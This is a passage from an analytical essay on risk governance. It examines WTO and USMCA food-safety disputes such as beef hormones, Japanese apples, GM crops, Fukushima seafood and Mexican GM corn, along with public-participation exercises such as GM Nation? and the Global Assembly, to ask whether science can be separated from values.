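Agreement on values does not by itself explain the success on ozone, even though nobody wanted more skin cancer and few people cared which gas was in their spray cans. Governments also say they want to limit global warming, and they have written a temperature goal into a treaty, but they made limited progress once they had to divide up the cost.

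Giving up CFCs cost much less than giving up fossil fuels would. A few dozen companies made CFCs, and most households would barely notice a different refrigerant, whereas fossil fuels heat homes, run factories and fund some governments. Even so, China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help with the expense.

Substitutes also made agreement easier. Manufacturers already had other propellants for spray cans, so many countries could make large cuts early. Replacements for the CFCs in refrigerators took longer, but the chemical companies expected to develop and sell them. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986.

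The comparison with energy shows that having a substitute is not enough, and that who sells it may matter as much as what it costs. allAfrica's *General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling* quotes the UN secretary-general's view that renewables are now the cheapest form of energy. This is bad news for countries that sell oil, even though it is good news for those that buy it. DuPont could hope to make money from whatever replaced CFCs, but Saudi Arabia cannot expect solar panels abroad to replace its income from oil.

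Low costs usually make international agreement easier, as they did when governments agreed to stop using CFCs. But the relatively low direct cost of spraying particles for solar geoengineering might let a single large country start without anyone else's agreement. Some supporters see solar geoengineering as a way to limit climate damage while emissions fall, whereas opponents expect governments to use it instead of cutting emissions.

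Three cases cannot show how much each factor contributed, particularly because the factors affect one another. People agree on values more easily when acting on them costs little, so what Winickoff and colleagues call consensus may partly reflect the cost of a policy. A risk may look settled only until people have to pay to address it.

### Who decides which kind of risk it is?

The hardest objection to any such scheme is that somebody has to classify the risk, and governments will fight over the classification. An importing country wants a panel to call a risk contested because the country will then receive more deference, while the exporter wants the panel to call it settled.

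Evidence about the level of consensus can often be read either way. Codex took seven years to agree on principles for assessing GM foods, and Winickoff and colleagues treat this stalemate as a strong sign of low consensus. But Codex adopted the principles in July 2003, a month before the United States, Canada and Argentina asked for a WTO panel. Winickoff and colleagues also count an international standard as a sign of agreement, so an American lawyer could cite the same history to argue that the risk was becoming settled.

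People can also manufacture disagreement. In 1986 the US Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, and tobacco companies spent years disputing it. If a panel had measured consensus by counting objections, the companies could have paid to make the risk look less settled than it was. A government could similarly alarm its own shoppers and then present polls of them to a panel in Geneva.

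It is also unclear whose agreement counts. If nearly everyone in one country fears a food and nearly everyone in another is happy to eat it, there is strong consensus within each country but none between them. Winickoff and colleagues would probably call this a contested risk and defer to both governments. But their test mixes evidence of national opinion with evidence of international agreement, and a panel would need to assess the two separately.

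The best reply to critics of this approach is that every other approach also classifies risks, but less openly. A tribunal treats all risks as though science could settle them if it demands the same scientific proof for every restriction, and as though science could not if it always defers. A panel that classifies each case has to give reasons, which both governments can challenge with evidence about the technology's age, the existing standards and the problems of measurement. They may dispute the classification bitterly, but that question is narrower than whether the food is safe.

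A panel's ability to correct a mistake also matters. Under the proposal by Winickoff and colleagues, a country that wins time for a contested risk has to produce the studies it promised, and the panel then reviews the case again. Renn similarly expects that experts who discuss a complex risk may find more uncertainty or ambiguity than they anticipated, and officials would then bring in more people. If informed and independent people still disagree about the classification, it seems reasonable to start with the more open procedure. This need not delay action. The governments in Montreal limited CFCs first and kept the science under review.

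This reply is strongest in trade law, where a panel already has the authority to hear both sides and decide, and much weaker elsewhere. In Nairobi, supporters of an expert group treated solar geoengineering as a problem that more knowledge might help solve. Many opponents denied that ignorance was the problem, and no one in the room had the authority to decide between the two sides.

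## Can international judges separate science from values? The trade disputes

Trade tribunals have the authority to decide whether the evidence supports a country's health rule, but they must do so without choosing the country's acceptable level of risk. Their rulings are therefore a good test of whether anyone can separate the facts about a risk from the values used to judge it. The judges must publish their reasons, and the losing side's lawyers then look for mistakes in them.

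### Beef hormones in 1998

From 1989 the European Community refused to import beef from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, claiming a risk of cancer. European shoppers had been nervous about hormones since about 1980, when an illegal one turned up in Italian baby food made from veal. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the six hormones legally, replied that the residues were harmless. Codex had sided with them on five of the six in 1995, but only by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

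The first panel in *EC – Hormones* treated risk assessment as purely scientific and assigned everything else to risk management. The Appellate Body rejected this division in 1998, finding no basis for it in the text of the SPS Agreement. It wrote that assessors may look beyond the laboratory to risk "in human societies as they actually exist". The Community could therefore include the risk that farmers would inject the hormones wrongly or buy them on the black market. Similarly, an assessment of a fungicide could include the risk to workers who take off their protective suits.

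Five years before Codex called for a "functional separation", the judges who applied the main treaty on food trade declined to read a requirement of separation into it. They still demanded a scientific assessment and left the level of protection to the Community, so the decision was less of a setback for separation in practice than for separation as a legal rule.

The Community lost anyway. It was allowed to consider misuse but had not assessed it, and its cancer studies dealt with the hormones in general, not with residues in meat. The best evidence for the ban came from one of the panel's own experts, George Lucier, who estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer and that one of those cases would come from eating hormone-treated meat. The judges said that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists, but that this single estimate did not rest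 on studies of residues and could not outweigh the other evidence. They concluded that the ban lacked the required "rational relationship" to a risk assessment.

The Community was entitled to decide that one extra cancer per million women was too many, and the judges did not dispute that. They objected that the evidence for the number was weak. But how much evidence a government needs before it may act depends partly on whether it is worse to ban safe beef or to allow harmful beef, a question toxicologists cannot answer.

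The judges were more generous about the Community's motives. The Community let pig farmers use two growth promoters, carbadox and olaquindox, that were also suspected of causing cancer, and the judges agreed that it had no good reason to be more lenient about them. They still did not conclude that the beef ban was disguised protectionism, because the public's anxiety about hormones was real and had lasted for years. As Guzman describes, the Community then kept the ban and put up with American trade sanctions.

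### Apples and the limits of deference

Japan had no fire blight, a bacterial disease that can kill apple and pear trees, and wanted to keep it out. It admitted American apples only from disease-free orchards that had a 500-metre buffer zone and were inspected three times a year. The United States argued that ripe, healthy-looking apples do not spread the disease. A WTO panel consulted scientists, agreed with the United States, and called Japan's rules "clearly disproportionate" to the risk.

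On appeal in *Japan – Apples*, Japan argued that the panel should have deferred to Japan's cautious way of weighing the evidence. The Appellate Body rejected this argument in 2003 because panels must assess the facts objectively, which they cannot do if they simply accept an importing country's reading of them. It also held that a country may impose provisional restrictions under Article 5.7 only if there is too little evidence to assess a risk, not merely because some uncertainty remains after many studies.

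Nobody in this dispute wanted fire blight to spread, and scientists could study each step by which an infected apple might reach an orchard. The dispute would sit near the settled end of the certainty-consensus continuum, and it is the one in which the separation between science and values held up best. Even so, calling the controls "clearly disproportionate" means weighing their burden against the danger, which goes beyond a finding of fact. The panel's experts had also advised some caution about dropping all the controls at once on islands free of the disease. That advice combines knowledge of bacteria with a view about how much an irreversible mistake matters.

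Japan first cut the buffer zone to 10 metres. A second panel found in 2005 that the revised rules still lacked scientific support, and Japan then agreed to accept ripe apples without symptoms from any orchard. Japan kept its separate rules on insect pests, so American growers gained less than they had hoped.

### Modified crops and sufficient science

The *EC – Biotech* case concerned a much more contested risk. From 1999 to 2003 the European Community approved no new GM crops or foods. Six of its member states also banned some crops it had already approved, citing allergies, antibiotic resistance, harm to insects and the spread of genes to other plants. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought complaints.

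In its 2006 report of more than 1,000 pages, the panel declined to say whether GM food was safe. It found that the halt in approvals had caused "undue delay", a procedural fault. It rejected the national bans on scientific grounds. The Community's own expert committees had reviewed the crops and been able to assess their risks, so the panel concluded that the evidence was sufficient and that the six countries could not use Article 5.7. The bans also did not follow from the committees' assessments, which were favourable.

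The panel reasoned that a government's protection goals do not affect whether there is enough evidence to assess a risk. This is the strictest separation of science from values in any of these rulings, and I think it is wrong, or at least too simple. A 90-day feeding study in rats may be enough for a ministry concerned about poisoning, but a ministry concerned about soil life over twenty years could reasonably find almost no relevant evidence in it. The panel did leave such a ministry one option, which is to treat the uncertainties that assessors report as a reason for a stricter rule.

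Winickoff, Jasanoff, Wynne and their two colleagues had sent the panel an unsolicited brief making similar arguments, and two coalitions of campaign groups also sent briefs. The panel said it was free to consider them but did not find it necessary. It also declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol, which leaves more room for caution, because some WTO members had not joined it. The public could therefore contribute very little to a ruling about a technology that many people distrusted.

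European approvals resumed in 2004, and Canada and Argentina settled in 2009 and 2010. Several national bans remained in place after the ruling. In 2015 the European Union changed its law so that member states could forbid the planting of an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Nineteen of the 28 members used the new power for all or part of their territory. Governments that had spent years defending their bans on scientific grounds could now defend them as choices about farming, which was probably a more honest account of many governments' reasons.

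### Beef again, and a looser test

The European Community had meanwhile commissioned 17 new studies of the beef hormones. In 2003 it made its ban on one of them, oestradiol, permanent, saying that the hormone can damage DNA and has no safe dose. It banned the other five provisionally. It then argued that it had complied with the 1998 ruling and that the United States and Canada should lift their sanctions. A panel disagreed after choosing between the views of its scientific advisers.

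The Appellate Body overturned that decision in *US – Continued Suspension* (2008) and told panels to stop doing their own risk assessments and deciding whether the government reached the right answer. A panel should instead check that the science comes from a qualified and respected source and meets the standards of its field, even if most scientists take another view. It should then check that the government's reasoning from that science is coherent and that the conclusions support the measure.

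This is close to Button's "reasonable regulator", and to the middle ground that Guzman thought impossible. Someone still has to decide which science counts as respectable, so Gieryn's boundary work continues, but it applies to credentials instead of findings. Judges can assess credentials with fewer mistakes than they would make in choosing between theories of how oestradiol causes cancer.

After ten years of rulings, the judges of the highest trade tribunal also departed from the *EC – Biotech* panel by accepting that values can legitimately enter a risk assessment at the start. A government's chosen level of protection may affect the assessment's scope or method, as long as it does not fix the result in advance. For example, a country that will tolerate almost no cancer can reasonably ask its scientists to look at rarer effects.

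The Appellate Body also thought the panel's choice of experts was unfair to the Community. Two of them had helped to write the international assessments of the hormones that the Community was disputing, so the panel had in effect asked them to judge criticism of their own work. This problem is hard to avoid, because the people who know most about a hormone have often already advised somebody about it.

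The Appellate Body did not decide whether the ban was lawful, because it could not finish the analysis without sound findings of fact. Negotiators settled the dispute with a 2009 agreement. The Community opened a quota for beef raised without the hormones, at first 20,000 tonnes a year, and the United States phased out its sanctions. The agreement gave American ranchers some sales and let the Community keep its ban, without requiring either side to concede anything about cancer.

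### Radioactive fish

The dispute between Japan and South Korea shows best how a tribunal can go wrong by looking for a number. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, South Korea required extra radiation tests on Japanese food. In 2013 it banned 28 kinds of fishery product from eight Japanese prefectures. Japan did not ask the WTO to let everything in. It proposed that South Korea test each product for radioactive caesium alone, and reject anything with more than 100 becquerels per kilogram. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.)

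South Korea already applied that caesium limit to food in general. It also limited the radiation dose a person should receive from man-made radioactive substances in food to 1 millisievert a year. People receive on average two or three millisieverts a year from natural sources. By the standard conversion for adults, a kilogram of fish with 100 becquerels of caesium-137 gives a dose of about 0.0013 millisieverts, so an adult would have to eat about 770 kilograms of it in a year to reach the limit.

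Japan also had to account for substances that caesium tests do not detect, such as strontium and plutonium. Its data showed that food under the caesium limit contained very little of them. Japan calculated that South Koreans' exposure under its proposal would be at most 0.8 millisieverts a year, or 0.94 in the worst case. The panel's experts supported this, and in 2018 the panel agreed that the dose would stay below 1 millisievert even if South Koreans ate nothing but Japanese food. Before the accident, Japanese products had made up 0.37 per cent of the South Korean food market.

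As a finding about radiation, this looks solid. But South Korea had described its acceptable level of risk in three parts, which the WTO Appellate Body's *Korea* (2019) sets out:

- Radioactivity in food should stay at the levels of the ordinary environment, meaning those that would exist without a major nuclear accident.
- Contamination should be as low as reasonably achievable.
- The dose should be below 1 millisievert a year.

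The panel accepted all three but tested only the last. It said Japan would meet its burden by showing that its proposal kept the dose under 1 millisievert.

Suppose a fish from Fukushima contains 20 becquerels of caesium per kilogram and one from elsewhere contains 0.2, both far below the limit. South Korea could argue that the first level is not as low as reasonably achievable, because its shoppers can easily buy the second fish. Japan could argue that "reasonably" must take account of the fishing crews who lose their living over a trivial dose. Better measurements would not settle the argument, because it is about what counts as reasonable.

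The WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel because it had accepted South Korea's three-part aim but then ignored the two qualitative parts, treating them as though they were part of the 1 millisievert limit. A government may describe its acceptable level of risk in words, as long as the words are precise enough for a tribunal to apply the treaty. The panel could have ruled that the qualitative aims were too vague, or that the numerical limit already covered them, but it would have had to explain why.

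Those two parts were open to suspicion. The panel had seen no evidence of how South Korea developed its three-part aim or where its laws contained it. One expert had called "as low as reasonably achievable" a process with "no easily discernible end point". If a government can add such a phrase after a complaint arrives, it becomes very hard to show that a milder measure would achieve its aim. The appeal judges noticed this difficulty but left it unresolved because the panel had made no finding on it.

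The WTO Appellate Body also reversed the panel's finding of discrimination. The SPS Agreement forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries where similar conditions prevail, and the panel had found conditions similar enough by comparing the contamination measured in Japanese food with that in food from elsewhere. The Appellate Body said that the panel also had to consider conditions in Japan that might affect food later, even if they had not yet affected any fish. The panel had observed that radioactive material can be more concentrated near its source. This is a choice about framing, because a tribunal will see the risk differently if it considers the damaged reactor beside the sea as well as the fish on sale.

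No tribunal has found the ban lawful, although South Koreans widely took the result as a victory for it. The judges overturned the findings against the ban on trade restriction and discrimination, but said they took no view on the contamination levels or diets in the case. WTO appeal judges cannot send a case back to the panel, so nobody applied the correct test to the facts. The judges in this case also upheld findings that South Korea had not published its rules properly. Its press release had announced a ban on "all fishery products", for instance, but the ban also covered products that people would not normally put in that category.

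The ban is still in force. In 2023 an official quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Government* said it would stay until Japan supplied missing data on the water that escaped after the accident, and called the ban the act of an independent sovereign nation. After South Korea said it might join the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, another official said the restrictions would remain until the public's concerns had gone, according to Adnkronos' *S. Korea to Hold Talks with Japan on Joining CPTPP*. Data from Japan could satisfy the first official but might not ease the public's concerns.

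South Korean shoppers seem less worried about Japanese fish in general. KBS World's *日本産水産物の輸入額が急増 福島事故前の水準上回る* reports that imports of Japanese seafood reached $247 million in 2025, the highest since 2007, all from outside the eight prefectures. The ban may reassure shoppers, or they may never have been as frightened as their government assumed, and the figures fit both explanations.

Japan has since turned to diplomacy. According to Japan Today's *Japan sounds out S Korea on talks to lift Fukushima seafood curbs*, government sources told Kyodo that Japan had sounded out Seoul about regular talks between food officials, hoping to reassure the South Korean public. In June, The Korea Times' *Seoul denies report of Japan's request for talks on Fukushima seafood import* (2026) reported that South Korea's foreign ministry denied receiving a formal request. Japan's best leverage may be the CPTPP,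 because Japan and every other member must agree before a new country can join. In October, Ji (2026) reported in *Lee orders fresh review of CPTPP bid from scratch* that President Lee Jae Myung had ordered officials to start their study of membership again.

### Zero risk and Mexican corn

The most recent of the six disputes arose outside the WTO, under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), whose food safety rules closely follow the SPS Agreement. In February 2023 Mexico banned GM corn in dough and tortillas and told its agencies to replace it gradually in animal feed and other foods. Mexicans eat corn daily, often in large amounts, and the government was concerned about residues of the weedkiller glyphosate and about proteins from the inserted genes. It also wanted to protect native corn varieties, which matter greatly to indigenous and farming communities.

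The panel ruled on 20 December 2024, and the United States won all seven of its claims. Mexico did win an argument about values, because the panel accepted that a country may choose zero risk as its acceptable level. But the panel said that Mexico still needed a risk assessment suited to the circumstances, and that the collection of studies it had submitted did not qualify. Mexico had gathered the studies without analysing them. It had not named the experts who prepared the collection, identified the hazards or estimated Mexicans' exposure. The collection also took no account of the assessments Mexico's own regulators had made when they approved GM corn. The panel therefore found that the measures were based on neither international standards nor an appropriate risk assessment, according to the conclusions reproduced in CBAN's *CUSMA USMCA GMO corn panel decision summary* (2024).

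Some trade lawyers object that the panel narrowed the political choice by tying it to the assessment. They read WTO law as giving governments wide freedom to set their level of protection, whether or not they have first completed an assessment. They also complain that the panel used the missing assessment several times, first as a violation in itself and then as a reason to find that the measures lacked a basis in scientific principles, went further than necessary and restricted trade too much.

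The first complaint seems overstated, since Mexico kept its aim and lost only the measure, which would also have required evidence under WTO rules. But the freedom to choose zero risk is more limited than it sounds. In *EC – Hormones*, the judges said that a country cannot assess as a risk the theoretical uncertainty that always remains because science can never prove absolute safety. A government may therefore aim for zero harm from a danger it has identified, but it will struggle to aim for zero exposure to the "unknown unknowns" that Wynne wants regulators to take seriously. The second complaint is stronger, because one omission decided questions that are separate under the treaty.

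The panel's reasoning about native corn is harder to defend as pure science. Mexico feared that GM corn would cross with native varieties. The panel replied that ordinary hybrid corn from outside can cross with them too, and that Mexico had not shown why inserted genes would be worse. Treat (2025), in *Trade Panel Rules Against Food Sovereignty, Indigenous Rights and Biodiversity*, criticises the panel for returning to this argument each time it rejected one of Mexico's defences. Treat's institute had submitted comments in support of Mexico, but the criticism has some merit. Even if a geneticist regards both kinds of crossing as equally disruptive to a plant's genes, a community that treats its corn as an inheritance may mind crossing with GM corn far more, and no genetic evidence would show that it was mistaken. But Mexico was asking foreign farmers to bear the cost of that distinction,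 and Treat concedes that there was no clear response to the panel's point.

The panel did accept that Mexico's concerns were genuine. It suggested that Mexico address them through a proper risk assessment and measures based on scientific principles, and discuss them with the other two countries. Treat sees this as a narrow way for Mexico to try again, with zero risk already accepted as a legitimate aim. This resembles the procedural review that Howse and others favour, although a panel that confined itself to procedure would not have compared two kinds of crossing.

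According to Opportimes, Mexico's government disagreed with the ruling but said it would respect it, partly because the same system had ruled in Mexico's favour over cars. On 6 February 2025 it declared both measures without effect, and USTR welcomed the decision the same day in *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* (2025). Mexico was the largest foreign market for American corn, buying $5.6 billion of it in 2024. It was under great pressure, because President Trump had threatened a 25 per cent tariff on Mexican goods and, on 3 February, had suspended it for only a month. It is impossible to tell how much of Mexico's compliance was due to the ruling and how much to the tariff threat.

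In March Mexico amended its constitution to ban the planting of genetically modified (GM) corn. The United States had not challenged the restrictions on planting, so the amendment protects native corn without reopening the dispute. But it could make a future import ban harder to defend. The panel had already reasoned that, because Mexican farmers could not grow GM corn, a ban on eating it would in practice fall on imports.

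### What the rulings settled

In all six disputes the judges accepted that the importing government could choose its own level of risk, which kept that political choice separate from the science. The separation was much weaker within the risk assessments, where the judges had to decide how strong a minority opinion must be, what evidence is enough, whether a precaution is out of proportion, and whether two ways of altering a plant differ in any way that matters. Such choices made little difference only in the apple dispute, because everyone wanted to avoid the same thing and the evidence was plentiful.

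That favours the weaker form of separation, in which officials and scientists state who made each choice, over the claim that facts and values can be cleanly separated. It also gives some support to those who want to match the procedure to the kind of risk. But six disputes are a small and unrepresentative sample. WTO members have raised more than 500 concerns about each other's food, animal and plant health rules in the committee that oversees the SPS Agreement, and most never reach a panel. The easy ones tend to drop out early, so separation may work better in daily practice than in famous cases.

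The rulings explained the disputes better than they ended them. Japan changed its apple rules after losing twice, and Mexico withdrew its measures in seven weeks. The beef dispute, which took up two of the six rulings, ended in a deal over quotas. The dispute over GM crops faded as Europeans resumed approvals and found another legal basis for refusing to plant them. The dispute over Fukushima fish has continued for more than seven years after its ruling. Governments gave up restrictions when the public cared little about them or the other side had a lot of leverage. There is no sign that any of the six rulings persuaded frightened consumers that a food was safe.

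### Appeals to an empty bench

*Korea – Radionuclides* was the last dispute under the SPS Agreement that the Appellate Body decided. The United States had been blocking the appointment of new judges since 2017, complaining that the existing ones exceeded their powers. In December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case, and the last one's term ended in November 2020.

Panels still hear disputes, and some losing governments accept their reports. But a panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can block it indefinitely by appealing to a body that has no members. Governments have done this more than twenty times. The European Union, China, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and several dozen others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but they have seldom done so. The United States and India have not joined the arrangement.

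For a country outside it, the result is something like the full deference that Guzman proposed, but without the safeguards. A government that appeals to an appeals body with no members also escapes the rules on discrimination, openness and less restrictive alternatives.

The vacancy also means that nobody can correct a panel's mistakes. In 2019 South Korea got a finding reversed by showing that the panel had replaced the country's stated aims with a number. Today a government in that position could only block the whole report, including the parts the panel got right. Mexico could not appeal either, because its agreement with the United States and Canada does not provide for appeals. The corn panel read some of the rules that this agreement shares with the WTO more broadly than WTO judges had. For example, it applied them to the planned replacement of GM corn before Mexico had set a date.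 Later panels may or may not follow that reading.

Large importers can still defend themselves with tariffs of their own, as the United States did in effect with Mexico. A small country has no such option when a richer one keeps out its fruit or fish for bad reasons. It can win its case before a panel and still be unable to make the ruling binding.

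## Does public participation improve risk decisions?

The trade panel on GM crops did not think it needed the briefs that campaigners and scholars had sent. But several European governments have asked for the public's views on these crops, and since 2009 a few organisers have tried to consult people worldwide on other subjects. Supporters of public participation claim that it improves the assessment of a risk, makes people more willing to accept the decision, and influences the decision itself. They often treat these three claims as one, but a public debate might succeed on one count and fail on the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

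### The Farm Scale Evaluations

The best-known evidence that participation improves assessment comes from Britain. In 1998 four GM crops (beet, maize, and spring and winter oilseed rape) were close to approval there. Companies had modified them to survive weedkillers that destroy almost every other plant in a field. Regulators had found the crops safe to eat and found no direct harm to the environment. But if farmers could kill nearly every weed, skylarks and other birds might lose the seeds and insects they live on. According to The Independent, English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, feared "green concrete", its term for fields with nothing in them but the crop.

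The government announced a set of trials, the Farm Scale Evaluations, in October 1998. Farmers sowed half of each field with the GM crop and half with a conventional variety, and managed both much as they would have commercially. Scientists then counted the weeds, insects, spiders, slugs and snails in each half. Winickoff and colleagues report that the trials covered 273 fields, involved more than 100 scientists and cost £5.9 million. The scientists found substantially fewer weeds and insects in the GM halves of the spring rape and beet fields, but more in the GM halves of the maize fields.

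The question about birds came from ecologists, although Winickoff and colleagues credit the trials to the public, who wanted larger field tests closer to home. GMWatch (2002) republished essays by three people with very different opinions of the trials: Les Firbank, who led them; Tony Gilland, who thought them an unnecessary obstacle to a useful technology; and Robin Grove-White, who feared people would remember them as "a political con". All three trace the wildlife question to English Nature, and two also mention the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds. Grove-White's account matters most because he chaired Greenpeace UK at the time and later co-wrote the article that credits the public.

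The public seems to have supplied the pressure to find an answer. Grove-White describes a government that was stuck. Companies wanted to plant GM crops, shoppers were turning against GM food, and European law allowed a delay only if a country could point to a specific risk. The wildlife argument gave ministers a lawful reason to wait. English Nature had asked for a complete moratorium. The government refused, telling Parliament in May 1999 that it could protect the environment without one and had set up the trials (Hansard 1999). Ministers probably would not have spent £5.9 million studying weeds and beetles if the public had been happy to eat GM soya in 1998, though there is no way to test this.

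Experts therefore thought of the question without the public's help, but they were outside the committee that had assessed the crops, and they might never have got an answer without public anger. This supports consulting a wider range of experts at least as much as it supports public participation. Ordinary people had no part in designing the trials. Grove-White reports that many resented the government for choosing the sites without consulting them, and that some juries were reluctant to convict protesters who had attacked the crops.

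The trials also addressed a much narrower question than the one many people were asking. They were an excellent study of farmland weeds, but they did not deal with people's distrust of the companies behind GM crops. Firbank wrote that they did not address moral or economic objections either, and that genetic modification was incidental to the experiment, because any crop that tolerated the same weedkillers would have had the same effect.

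### American failures and a wider sample

Winickoff and colleagues also cite two American mistakes as evidence. StarLink, a maize approved only as animal feed, was recalled after it turned up in human food. The recall led the US government to stop approving crops for feed alone. The government's scientific advisers concluded that the maize's added protein had a medium probability of being an allergen but a low probability of causing a reaction. Government scientists tested blood from 17 people who thought StarLink had made them ill and found no sign of an allergy to the protein.

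The second mistake came to light in October 2002. A company called ProdiGene had grown maize that produced a protein for use in medicines. Stray plants came up in the following year's crop, and an unknown amount of the maize went into storage with about 500,000 bushels of soybeans.

Winickoff and colleagues think a more inclusive assessment might have prevented both this failure and StarLink. But again, the people best placed to warn regulators were probably those who grew and handled the grain. European farmers planted so few GM crops that Europe's more open assessments were never tested in the same way, so Europe cannot serve as a comparison.

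In 2002 the American researcher Thomas Beierle reviewed a broader sample of 239 published case studies of public and stakeholder involvement in environmental decisions in the United States. In most of the cases with relevant evidence, the participants had improved on the existing plan or contributed new information or ideas. This is evidence against the worry that participation lowers the quality of decisions. It is weaker evidence that participation raises quality, because Beierle relied on the judgement of whoever wrote up each case, and scholars may prefer to write about processes that worked. Few of the cases included a parallel process without public participation for comparison.

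### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government consulted the public on GM crops through a debate called "GM Nation?", which ran for six weeks in June and July and cost about £500,000. The organisers had first held nine workshops to find out which issues people wanted to discuss. About 675 meetings followed, most arranged by local groups, and some 37,000 people returned a questionnaire. More than half of the respondents said they did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances, and 86 per cent were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food.

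Anyone could come to a meeting or fill in a form, so the results mostly reflected the views of people who already cared about the subject. To check the results, the organisers recruited 77 people from different backgrounds who had not been active in the controversy. They met in ten groups, spent two weeks reading and talking to others, and then met again. At first they were less hostile and less certain than the people who had volunteered. As they learned more, they became more willing to see benefits for medicine and for poor countries, but also more worried about the risks.

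A third set of results came from a survey of 1,363 people that independent evaluators commissioned after the debate. It found 36 per cent opposed to GM food, 13 per cent in favour and 39 per cent neither for nor against. The 37,000 questionnaires mainly measure how strongly the most interested people felt, so their greater number does not make them stronger evidence of what the country thought. A minister would need the survey to learn that, and the small groups to learn what people would think after studying the subject.

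The groups offer little evidence that people who learn about a technology will come to accept it. They also don't show that the debate reduced support for the government's decision. Testing acceptance would have required growing a GM crop after the debate and seeing how people reacted, which never happened.

In March 2004 the government refused to allow GM beet and spring rape because they harmed wildlife, and approved GM maize on conditions. Four days earlier, a parliamentary committee had said that the trials did not justify approving the maize. According to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004), the committee called the comparison invalid because farmers had sprayed the conventional maize with atrazine, a weedkiller that the European Union had decided to ban. In Farmers Weekly's *Committee slams GM decision*, committee members complained that ministers had not bothered to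 consider their objections in depth. The objection to the comparison was fair but not decisive, since an analysis published in Nature that month found that the ban would reduce GM maize's advantage for wildlife but not remove it. At the end of March Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it, saying that the government's conditions made it uneconomic.

The dispute over atrazine illustrates Jasanoff's warning that openness can lead opponents to look for flaws in each other's evidence. The scientists had published their methods, so critics could see exactly what the farmers had sprayed. This scrutiny was useful, but it also gave both sides a new point to dispute.

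The first trial results came out in October 2003, about three months after the public meetings had ended, so people discussed GM crops without the most expensive evidence anyone had gathered about them. Farmers Weekly's *Farm-scale GM trials 'not enough'* (2001) reported that the government's own advisory commission had said the trials should not settle the matter and that ministers should also weigh ethical and economic issues. But ministers' stated reasons for refusing two crops and approving the third closely followed the wildlife counts, and it is hard to find a part of the decision that depended on "GM Nation?".

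### Influence and the choice of questions

Bütschi and Nentwich surveyed public exercises in technology assessment in 2002 and found that they rarely had a demonstrable impact on political decisions. A survey of this kind must miss some influence, because a minister may change course without saying why. It can also overstate influence, when a minister praises a citizens' report for recommending what the government had already planned.

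Denmark is one of the clearer exceptions. In 1987 a panel of lay citizens questioned experts on gene technology and wrote a report, and Parliament then decided not to fund work on genetically modified animals under its new biotechnology research programme. A technology board attached to Parliament had organised the panel while politicians still had to decide how to spend the money, an advantage that most later panels lacked.

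In *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, Levidow (2007) looked at the Danish conference and four later exercises on GM crops, one in Germany, one in France and two in Britain. The sponsors' aims included educating the public, finding out what people thought, countering views they considered extreme, and managing conflict. The sponsors also decided in advance which questions counted as scientific and which as policy, and what lay people could speak about. Levidow argues that this pushed aside the question of whether farming needed GM crops at all. The exercises, which Levidow says tended to "biotechnologise democracy", helped to hold governments to account for how they regulated the technology, but not for their decision to promote it.

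The German exercise, in the early 1990s, fits this criticism best. Environmental groups wanted to compare weedkiller-resistant crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers concentrated on the risks of the crops, and the groups walked out before the end. Their departure greatly reduced the value of the exercise, because a report on a controversial technology is unlikely to persuade people whose representatives have rejected the process.

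Levidow drew mainly on other people's accounts and attended only parts of two British events, so the pattern is an interpretation of well-known cases rather than a measurement. Somebody also has to limit the question, or a three-day meeting about a weedkiller will become one about the future of farming, so a fairer test is whether participants can change the question when they find it too narrow. The workshops before "GM Nation?" gave people some chance to do so. But the government had already assigned the science and the economics to two separate reviews, so anyone who thought that safety depended on who profited from a crop had no obvious place to say so.

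### Consulting the world

An international exercise has the same problems. It must also find participants in countries with very different languages and levels of freedom, and there is no world parliament to receive their advice.

The Danish Board of Technology made an early attempt at international public participation with World Wide Views. On 26 September 2009, about 4,000 people in 38 countries discussed climate policy using the same questions and background material. National organisers recruited groups of around 100 people who roughly reflected their countries' populations. About nine in ten participants said it was urgent to reach a deal at the Copenhagen climate conference that December, but the conference ended without a binding treaty. The Board repeated the exercise in June 2015 with about 10,000 people in 76 countries. Governments reached an agreement in Paris six months later,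 after four years of negotiations, and it is hard to identify any clause that the citizens changed.

The Global Assembly of 2021 involved far fewer people for much longer. An algorithm picked 100 points on a world map, and community organisations near each point recruited candidates, from whom the organisers chose the members. The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks to discuss how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. A committee of experts chose that question, as the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process* explains. Some members had to put up with power cuts and poor connections, yet 98 of the 100 who started stayed to the end, according to the Global Assembly's guide for facilitators.

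*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest evaluation of the Assembly. The researchers used surveys, observation and 48 interviews. They found that members learned a lot but deliberated less. Many members treated the facilitators as teachers and the other members as classmates. The experts' talks were prerecorded, so members had little chance to question the speakers. Translation quality also varied. The members came from very different backgrounds, yet hardly anyone doubted climate change or challenged an economy based on growth. Curato had chaired one of the Assembly's advisory committees, so these criticisms are more credible than praise would have been.

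The Assembly gained endorsements from the UN secretary-general and the president of COP26, the climate conference in Glasgow, and its organisers spoke at several events there. But no government had agreed to consider its advice. The members were still revising their declaration when the conference ended, so they could present only an interim draft there. One organiser told Curato and colleagues that they had assumed from the start that institutions would ignore the recommendations. Two organisers later wrote that the Assembly probably had a limited effect on the negotiations, and the evaluators agreed.

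A second assembly, on food and climate, met online from 17 January to 14 March 2026. It had 105 members from more than 60 countries, and the organisers deliberately included slightly more people from regions that climate change threatens, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. The organisers paid members for their time, and a local host helped each member with translation and practical matters.

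| Exercise | Participants | Selection | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
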